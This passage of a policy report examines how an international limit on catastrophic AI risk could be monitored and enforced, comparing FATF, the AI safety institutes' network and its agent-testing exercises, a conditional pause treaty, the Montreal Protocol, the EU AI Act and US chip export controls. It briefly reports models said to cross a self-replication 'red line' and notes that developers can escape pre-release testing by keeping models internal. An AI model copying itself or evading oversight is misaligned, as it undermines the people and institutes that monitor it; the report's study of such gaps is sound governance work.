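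The lists also work because nearly every country needs access to the financial system that American and European banks dominate. The threat of being cut off from advanced AI chips could be at least as strong, but it would be weakest against the United States, as would the chip agreement that Belfield proposes.

Private firms have much less reason to help. If a chip seller makes $10,000 on each of 100,000 chips, it gives up $1 billion by refusing the order. With the same 2 per cent chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed $50 billion to outweigh that profit. A government could raise the chance of detection or threaten executives with prison, but it would be acting against some of its own most valuable companies. Lenders and insurers might be more cautious than chip sellers, since a large data centre can be a bad investment if it loses its suppliers, but they would have no influence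 over a project that a government paid for.

FATF has a poor record against powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted the country by February 2026, despite Ukraine's appeals, according to Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). Afronomicslaw, a site on international economic law and Africa, complains that FATF has never listed leading centres of financial secrecy such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg.

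Powerful members do at least submit to evaluation. In October 2026 FATF adopted a report on the United States, which it plans to publish in December, according to ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026). Even if the report is harsh, listing the United States would probably have little effect, because FATF would be asking the world's banks to avoid the country whose banks and currency give the lists much of their force. A similar list for AI would have the same problem with the country that controls AI chips.

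Peer evaluation is also far too slow to catch a forbidden training run. A run might take only a month, while FATF evaluations of a country are several years apart. Thomson described a similar gap in financial crime. In Thailand, stolen money can leave the financial system within five minutes, but victims take 20 hours on average to notice the fraud.

The method would be more useful for stopping smaller states from becoming havens for developers who want to avoid the cap. Evaluators could check whether a country's law requires data centres to report large training runs, and whether its regulator has the staff and independence to verify the reports. The national AI safety institutes, which already have a network, could lend experts. A bad rating might then deter chip suppliers and lenders from dealing with the country, particularly if their own governments held them responsible for what they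 supplied. The evaluators would need to visit data centres as well as read laws, or they could easily approve the kind of mock compliance that Walter found in East Asia.

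## The AI safety institutes and other AI forums

The institutes that could lend those experts are government offices that test advanced AI models and try to improve the tests. Britain opened the first in 2023. In November 2024, several of these offices met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States; China did not join.

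This looks like one of Slaughter's transgovernmental networks, but most of the institutes have no legal powers to use at home.

### From safety to measurement

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a technical forum with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and help for countries outside the network. Members share their results "as appropriate", so each decides what to withhold. The statement does not mention inspections, emergencies or penalties. The largest sum announced at the founding meeting was more than $11 million from governments and charities for research on AI-generated images and other synthetic content, according to the launch fact sheet (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

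In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become coordinator. The US institute had already dropped "safety" from its name. It now takes part in the network partly to "counter authoritarian influence" and "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

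The narrower purpose may have helped to keep the United States in the network under a president who dislikes AI regulation. The members have also kept working. They agreed on practices for automated tests in February 2026 and completed their first guidance document by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

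### What the third joint exercise found

The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages. The third exercise was more ambitious, and took place in July 2025 according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The list of participants includes every member of the network except the United States.

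The exercise tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The tools were simulated. Human reviewers and two other AI models judged each agent's work.

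The better of the two agents passed about 57 per cent of the tasks in its best language, and the other passed about 35 per cent in its best. In an earlier exercise on conversation, the best pass rates were about 99 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and topics. Some of the agents' failures were also not dangerous, since an agent could fail by refusing an innocent task or by being unable to use its tools.

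The results for the judging models matter more for a treaty. The two models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that had to audit a model during a month-long training run would therefore need many human reviewers or have to accept many wrong verdicts.

Britain led the tests of hacking ability, in which testers varied the settings to see how much the scores changed. One model did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, while the other model's score hardly changed. Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' ability. Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller test of data leaks in 12 routine tasks, partly to study how human and automated judgements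 differ (Singapore AISI (2026)).

Two governments that use different methods can easily reach opposite verdicts. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) gives an example from China. Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Common methods would make such disputes less frequent, which would help prepare for judging compliance, although the network does not judge compliance itself.

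### Who lets the institutes in

Institutes want to test a model before its release, when the developer can still fix it or hold it back. To do this, they need the developer's permission or a law that requires access. The American institute's access began with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump created a wider framework for evaluation and early access by executive order in June 2026, which was also voluntary.

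Britain's institute also depends on arrangements with the companies. In October 2026 it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). The institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore also appear to rely on cooperation. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over the most capable models sold in Europe.

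This did not guarantee Britain early access to new models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, although American testers had seen it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, which the White House had reportedly asked them to withhold from the British until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a US official who said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy was either newer or less strict than the official implied.

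The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the change the next day but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

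When Russia kept American inspectors out under New START, the United States could point to a treaty right that Russia had suspended. Britain had no right to early access, so the United States broke no rule when Britain lost it. The network to which both belonged had no complaints procedure, and Britain regained its access through personal diplomacy. Britain is a close American ally and has the best-funded testing institute of its kind, so Kenya, without those advantages, would presumably have had less success.

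### The summits and the United Nations

Governments also discuss AI at summits, held so far at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. China signed the Bletchley declaration, so the summits have a wider membership than the institutes' network. At Seoul, leading companies promised to set risk thresholds and to say what they would do if a model approached those thresholds.

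Each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Bello quotes the French non-profit CeSIA, which says that a floor each laboratory can move on its own "isn't a floor". Anthropic's original threshold covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups create and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met this wording on "a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It changed the wording the next month.

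The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research in a yearly report, which may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the subject. Neither covers military AI. The table lists what each forum can do today about the four tasks involved in a catastrophic-risk limit.

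| Forum | Watching | Judging compliance | Responding to incidents | Punishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutes' network | Partly: members test models that developers give them | No, but it develops common methods | No | No |
| AI summits | No: companies report on themselves | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Partly: it reviews evidence on AI in general | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No |

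Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states can't act on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a model has crossed it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" and to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Such standards could provide a shared definition of the thresholds, if the United States accepted them.

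Even the vocabulary is in dispute. An American executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and defines the two terms identically, so the US institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Bello points out that researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass humans in every area, which do not yet exist. If the word covers every AI system, a treaty cannot use it to set the threshold for stricter limits.

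### The national powers underneath

The forums can do little compared with a government that has leading AI companies on its territory. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly because of worries about cyber risks, which had also blocked the deployment of Anthropic's model Fable earlier that month. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

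The companies' written commitments are weaker. On 29 September, the day of the order on vocabulary, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would risk only the president's displeasure. The events of June suggest his displeasure can be a serious threat.

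American rules on incidents also mix requirements with voluntary measures. In October a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents. That month NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

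Congress could replace some of this improvisation with law. The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require leading developers to hire private auditors, licensed by the US institute, to assess whether the developers' precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The June 2026 draft did not oblige companies to follow an auditor's advice, though Transformer reports that an aide to Trahan promised a stronger version. Transformer also reports opposition from House Democrats and doubts among Republican leaders.

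The White House can act quickly through its influence over American companies, and it can stop a dangerous release. Other governments cannot rely on this influence to maintain an international limit, because the White House decides when to use it and does not have to explain its decisions to them. So far, the White House has used it to control who gets a finished model, which is of little help if the danger arises during training.

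### A network that can order a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose to give the institutes much more authority. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a compute threshold, above which a developer could continue only under supervision. It would work as follows:

- The institutes choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as methods improve.
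- During training, at intervals that the institutes approve, public auditors test the model with access to at least some of its inner workings.
- The developer has to convince the institutes that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Accredited private firms may check its security and management.
- If the institutes are not convinced, development pauses.

States would also track chips and data centres. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between governments. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need to include both the United States and China to be effective.

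They do not propose a number for the threshold, though it would determine how much work the institutes had. Other proposals they review start regulation at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, 100 H100s would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about seven hours, so a threshold that low would require the institutes to supervise university laboratories. The same chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and with that threshold the institutes could concentrate on a few large companies.

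The proposal is also unclear about who orders the pause. In the paper's abstract, the network has "authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations, the institutes determine the risk and states make sure development stops.

If each institute can order a pause only in its own country, the institutes are still a network. The American institute would audit American companies, the Chinese institute would audit Chinese ones, and each would have to trust the other's verdicts. Scholefield and colleagues expect something close to this, because an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Verdier's objection to regulatory networks applies strongly here because the institutes are part of their governments, and an institute whose government wanted to win an AI race would be under pressure to find the risks acceptable.

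Suppose instead that the institutes decide together. They would then need a voting rule. Let ten institutes test a model independently, and let each recognise a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If any one institute could order a pause, they would stop a safe model with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent.

If all ten institutes had to agree, they would have only an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of stopping a dangerous model. Requiring six votes would stop 97 per cent of dangerous models and almost no safe ones. Real votes would be less reliable, because institutes that use the same methods make the same mistakes, and some might vote as their governments told them to.

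The six-vote rule is the best of the three, but it would let foreign institutes halt an American company's project over the American government's objection. Together, the institutes would be a central authority that judges compliance, even with staff in ten capitals and no headquarters. Because states would still carry out the pause, this authority would belong beside the IAEA on the scale of institutions set out earlier, and it would share the IAEA's weakness if a powerful state refused to comply. The countries that resist a world inspectorate would probably resist this too.

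### What loose forums do well, and what they can't see

The members of the institutes' network nevertheless finished a joint test before they had formally founded the network, which is faster than a treaty body could have done it. Scholefield and colleagues cite Kristina Fort's argument that the institutes' expertise should let them write standards faster than the established international standards committee can, even if other countries consider the results less legitimate. Joining is politically easy for governments because membership commits them to so little. If the states are playing an assurance game, a shared understanding of the risks may be the most valuable thing an international body can provide.

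That understanding would have to include China. Scholefield and colleagues report that China had no official national institute when they wrote, but that researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. The network could invite these institutions to a joint exercise without a treaty. The United States seems very unlikely to agree while it uses the network to counter authoritarian influence, and the US and Chinese governments have arranged a separate dialogue.

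The other gap is in which models the institutes get to test. Developers offer them models that are about to go on sale, but increasingly use their most capable models internally first and may never release them. Bello cites a September paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems could automate AI research "without external visibility". In October OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which outsiders could not examine. The British institute itself says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

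Under the present arrangements, a company can avoid testing by not releasing its model. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would address this because its audits begin during training, whether or not the developer plans a release.

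## The Montreal Protocol and market access: penalties for outsiders

Unlike the AI forums, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 penalises governments that stay out. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. The protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. A country that kept making CFCs would still have benefited from the ozone layer that other countries were paying to protect.

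### Trade bans, payments and a mild committee

The treaty's trade rules appear in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Article 4*. Members had to ban imports of the original CFCs from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also had to list products containing these chemicals and stop importing them from non-members. A state that rejects a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals that amendment covers, so it faces trade bans on those chemicals too. Members may still trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data showing this.

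The negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that left nothing for customs officers to find. In 1993 the parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw little reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund that would cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such help. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

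Members that break the rules face mild treatment. A case can begin with a complaint from another member or an admission by the state itself. A committee of ten member states looks into it, and a meeting of all the parties then decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports and tied foreign aid to its progress, and Russia closed its last CFC plants around the end of 2000.

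### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

Gorecki (2019), writing for Columbia University's Earth Institute, contrasts the protocol with the Paris Agreement, under which countries make pledges knowing that nobody will punish them for falling short. The Montreal Protocol turned the same kind of problem into one of coordination, in which each country's preferred choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

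The economist Scott Barrett developed this argument, and *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates it with a model. Suppose there are five identical countries. Each one that protects the ozone layer provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself, while a country that does nothing saves 5. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off by 3 if it does nothing, whatever the others do, but each gets 10 if all five act and only 5 if none do.

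If we add trade, each country gains 3 from free trade with each partner, but members and outsiders impose tariffs on each other, which wipes out the gain between them. If k other countries have joined, a country gets 2(k + 1) + 3k by joining and 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k) by staying out.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from joining | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
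| Payoff from staying out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

A country gains by joining only when k is above 2.5, so the tipping point is three other members. Once three countries have joined, the rest want to join too, and when all five are members they trade freely and never have to use the tariffs. Before then, a country that joins is worse off. The first to join would get 2, compared with the 17 it could have had.

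Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that the threat of sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty also had a minimum participation clause. Such a treaty takes effect only after enough countries ratify it, so ratifying early carries no risk. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986.

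The trade ban also works only if the lost trade is valuable enough. If free trade were worth 1 per partner instead of 3, a country would join only after all four others had. If it were worth less than 0.75, a country would lose less from having no trading partners at all than the 3 it gains by doing nothing, and the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on students at two German universities, in groups of five. In one version, a single player could force the group to link trade with the public good. When trade was worth 3, 19 of 20 groups tried the link and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. When it was worth 1, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it reached the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Fewer groups tried the link at first, but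 those that did almost always succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the result supports having a participation clause.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) analysed when countries ratified treaties. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, it found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other countries to ratify, because of the trade ban. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process for sellers in non-member countries, whose market shrank with every country that joined.

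But limiting CFCs was easier than capping compute would be. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI developers have no substitute for a large training run. The United States also expected to gain from cutting its own CFCs even if other countries did not cut theirs, so the trade ban was never needed to make the most powerful country comply.

### The return of CFC-11

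The members had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American atmospheric agency NOAA and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that someone was probably making it again. The amount in the air was still falling, but since 2012 it had fallen only about half as fast as in the previous decade. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or 25 per cent, while governments were reporting almost no production.

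A year later Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. Readings at stations on South Korean and Japanese islands jumped when the wind brought polluted air from the mainland, and the team used wind models to work out where the emissions came from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because much of the world is too far from any monitoring station.

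The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The Chinese authorities inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise.

The treaty's own institutions did little in this case. Independent scientists and campaigners detected the violation, and the Chinese government punished it. In November 2018, the parties requested more information without naming China. The trade ban did not apply because China was a member. The arrangement worked because the violators were private firms that the Chinese government had little reason to protect, and because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, where any country can measure it.

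Detection still took more than five years. The ozone layer could withstand that delay because it recovers over decades and the extra emissions stopped fairly soon, but a compute cap could not work with a lag that long.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies or models, as meeting them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

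Each national government would do the detailed work. One version of the standards would require it to license:

- any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP;
- companies that train models with large amounts of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies and would have to report large training runs.

The organisation would then check that the country's laws met the standards and that its regulator could enforce them. It could also monitor companies directly for states that lacked a capable regulator and asked for help.

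Aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each government supervises its airlines but cannot ground a plane. The American aviation regulator, however, can ban a country's airlines if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards, and the European Union and China have related rules. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. A study of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which Trager and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It found that agreements with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

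Trager and colleagues also address free-riding on enforcement. To be certified, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then follow automatically, and the states that wanted to avoid them would be the ones that had to organise. The weakness, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that if one key market left, others might follow.

The import rule looks harder to apply than the export rule, because a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car part. The Montreal parties judged a similar ban, on goods made with CFCs, unfeasible. The proposed thresholds also leave a gap, since a site with just under 1,000 H100s would need no licence and, on the assumptions used earlier, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider nearby sites and the connections between them, and adjust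 the FLOP threshold as algorithms improve.

### A club of allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with a smaller group, the United States and its democratic allies. According to O'Keefe, these countries contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips and could use this position to set the terms of membership. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems away from countries outside the group. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and software.

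The benefits would serve the same purpose as the ozone fund. They might include cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could take shared chips or model files and then leave. This was less of a risk for the ozone fund, since a factory converted to make other chemicals is of little use for making CFCs.

O'Keefe thinks states are unlikely to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would still issue standards and send experts to inspect or evaluate members, and members would also evaluate each other, as they do in FATF. Both proposals therefore give a central body authority over standards and some of the checking, but leave penalties to member states. Trager and colleagues also let their organisation judge compliance, while O'Keefe does not say who would decide whether to expel a member.

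| Arrangement | Who watches | Who judges | Who punishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments report; independent scientists measure the air | Meeting of the parties | Members, mainly through trade bans on outsiders |
| Jurisdictional certification | National regulators, audited by the organisation | The organisation | Members, through their trade laws |
| Chips for Peace | National regulators, central experts and other members | Undecided | Members, by cutting off supplies |
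| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | European Commission, subject to the EU's court | European Commission |

### The European Union's powers

The last row is already law. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers providers that offer general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses one. Providers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

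The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

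These powers are only a few months old and have little track record. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then go to court, so a contested case would take much longer than a few months.

Within Europe, this is a strong central authority that monitors, judges and punishes. The member states could create it because they already shared a market and a court, and because it acts against companies rather than governments. Its power over a foreign company depends on how much the company wants European customers. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some of its models from the EU because of the regulatory environment there.

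### Where the threat fails

These arrangements would do little to deter a state that needs no foreign market. In Barrett and Dannenberg's example, a country that stays out when all the others have joined saves 3 and loses trade worth 12. If it expected to gain a lead worth 20 by doing AI work beyond the limit, it would still stay out. The countries in the example are also identical, whereas members that cut off trade with the United States might lose more than the United States would. China is less well supplied with chips than the United States but is trying to build an independent chip industry.

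Military projects are another gap. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, and O'Keefe observes that asking states to regulate their own projects may be harder than asking them to regulate private companies. The EU's law also exempts systems solely for military or national security purposes.

Threatening to restrict market access also has less effect on a model that nobody sells. The EU's law generally leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. A company could therefore often avoid both the Commission's checks and the institutes' tests by keeping a model in-house. Certifying whole countries would, in principle, handle this better. Companies would need the licence to train a model even if they didn't plan to release it, and a government that ignored secret training would put the trade of all its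 AI companies at risk. But someone would first have to discover the model, and a trade penalty doesn't help with that.

The legal risk seems more manageable. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. A WTO panel might ask how important the aim was, whether the restriction contributed to it, how much trade it blocked and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. An import ban on every product designed with uncertified AI could fail the last test if banning only the models would be enough. International standards would help the members' case, because WTO rules on technical barriers favour such standards.

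Retaliation is probably a bigger danger than a lawsuit. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, so a government that objects to a restriction has less reason to wait for a ruling. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Barrett and Dannenberg find that retaliation makes joining less attractive and raises the tipping point, because members also lose trade with everyone outside. A participation clause would keep early members from facing retaliation alone. But if the clause copied the Montreal Protocol and required states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power to join first, the agreement almost certainly could not take effect without the United States.

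## Export controls on AI chips

The United States already restricts trade in AI chips unilaterally, without a treaty. Since October 2022 it has tried to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The controls do not enforce an agreed limit, because neither country has accepted one. But a compute cap would depend on the same chokepoints in the chip supply chain, so the controls are useful evidence of what denying supplies can achieve.

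### Who holds the chokepoints

Several stages of making an AI chip depend on very few companies. Lithography machines print the circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A factory uses these machines to make the processor. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply the processor with data, and a packaging plant joins the two. Koopmanschap and Barten name the companies at each stage.

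| Stage | Who holds it | Home government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, for almost all of them | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale or quality | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea for the first two, United States for Micron |

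Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design chips but rely on these suppliers to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

American law reaches the foreign suppliers mainly through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, the rule can cover goods made abroad without American parts if they are the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant with essential American equipment. A chip designed by a Chinese company and made in a Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The requirement still applies after the chip is built into a server in a third country. A company that ignores the rule risks fines, prosecution or a place on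 the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American goods.

The United States still needs other governments to cooperate. Its officials cannot search a Taiwanese factory or a Malaysian warehouse without permission. A ban on sales of memory by Micron would achieve little if South Korea let its two companies go on selling memory to China. Limits on American chipmaking tools would also achieve little if the Netherlands and Japan kept selling theirs. These countries also bear much of the cost. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

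A bill in Congress, the Match Act, would make allies' cooperation less voluntary. The American government would first negotiate with key allies over sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, then impose its own controls on those sales. The current draft would require ASML's employees to get American permission to service restricted machines, which an earlier draft would have stopped them from servicing at all.

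### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the US export controls on AI chips. Its October 2022 rules restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. They also barred Americans, wherever they lived, from supporting Chinese factories that made certain chips (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*).

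Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS also began to require licences for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, which stopped them from buying through foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 BIS added another 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List and extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

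The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was the most ambitious. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions would get access to large clusters of chips and the best American models. This was fairly close to the trade clubs that O'Keefe and others have proposed, except that the United States alone set the conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

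Policy on sales to China then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. That summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms the following month. BIS would consider each application for an H200 or similar chip individually, instead of presuming it would refuse. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and they could not delay orders from American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

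The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns remote access. Chinese companies had been able to legally rent chips in other countries that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the new requirement applies to data centres anywhere that give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

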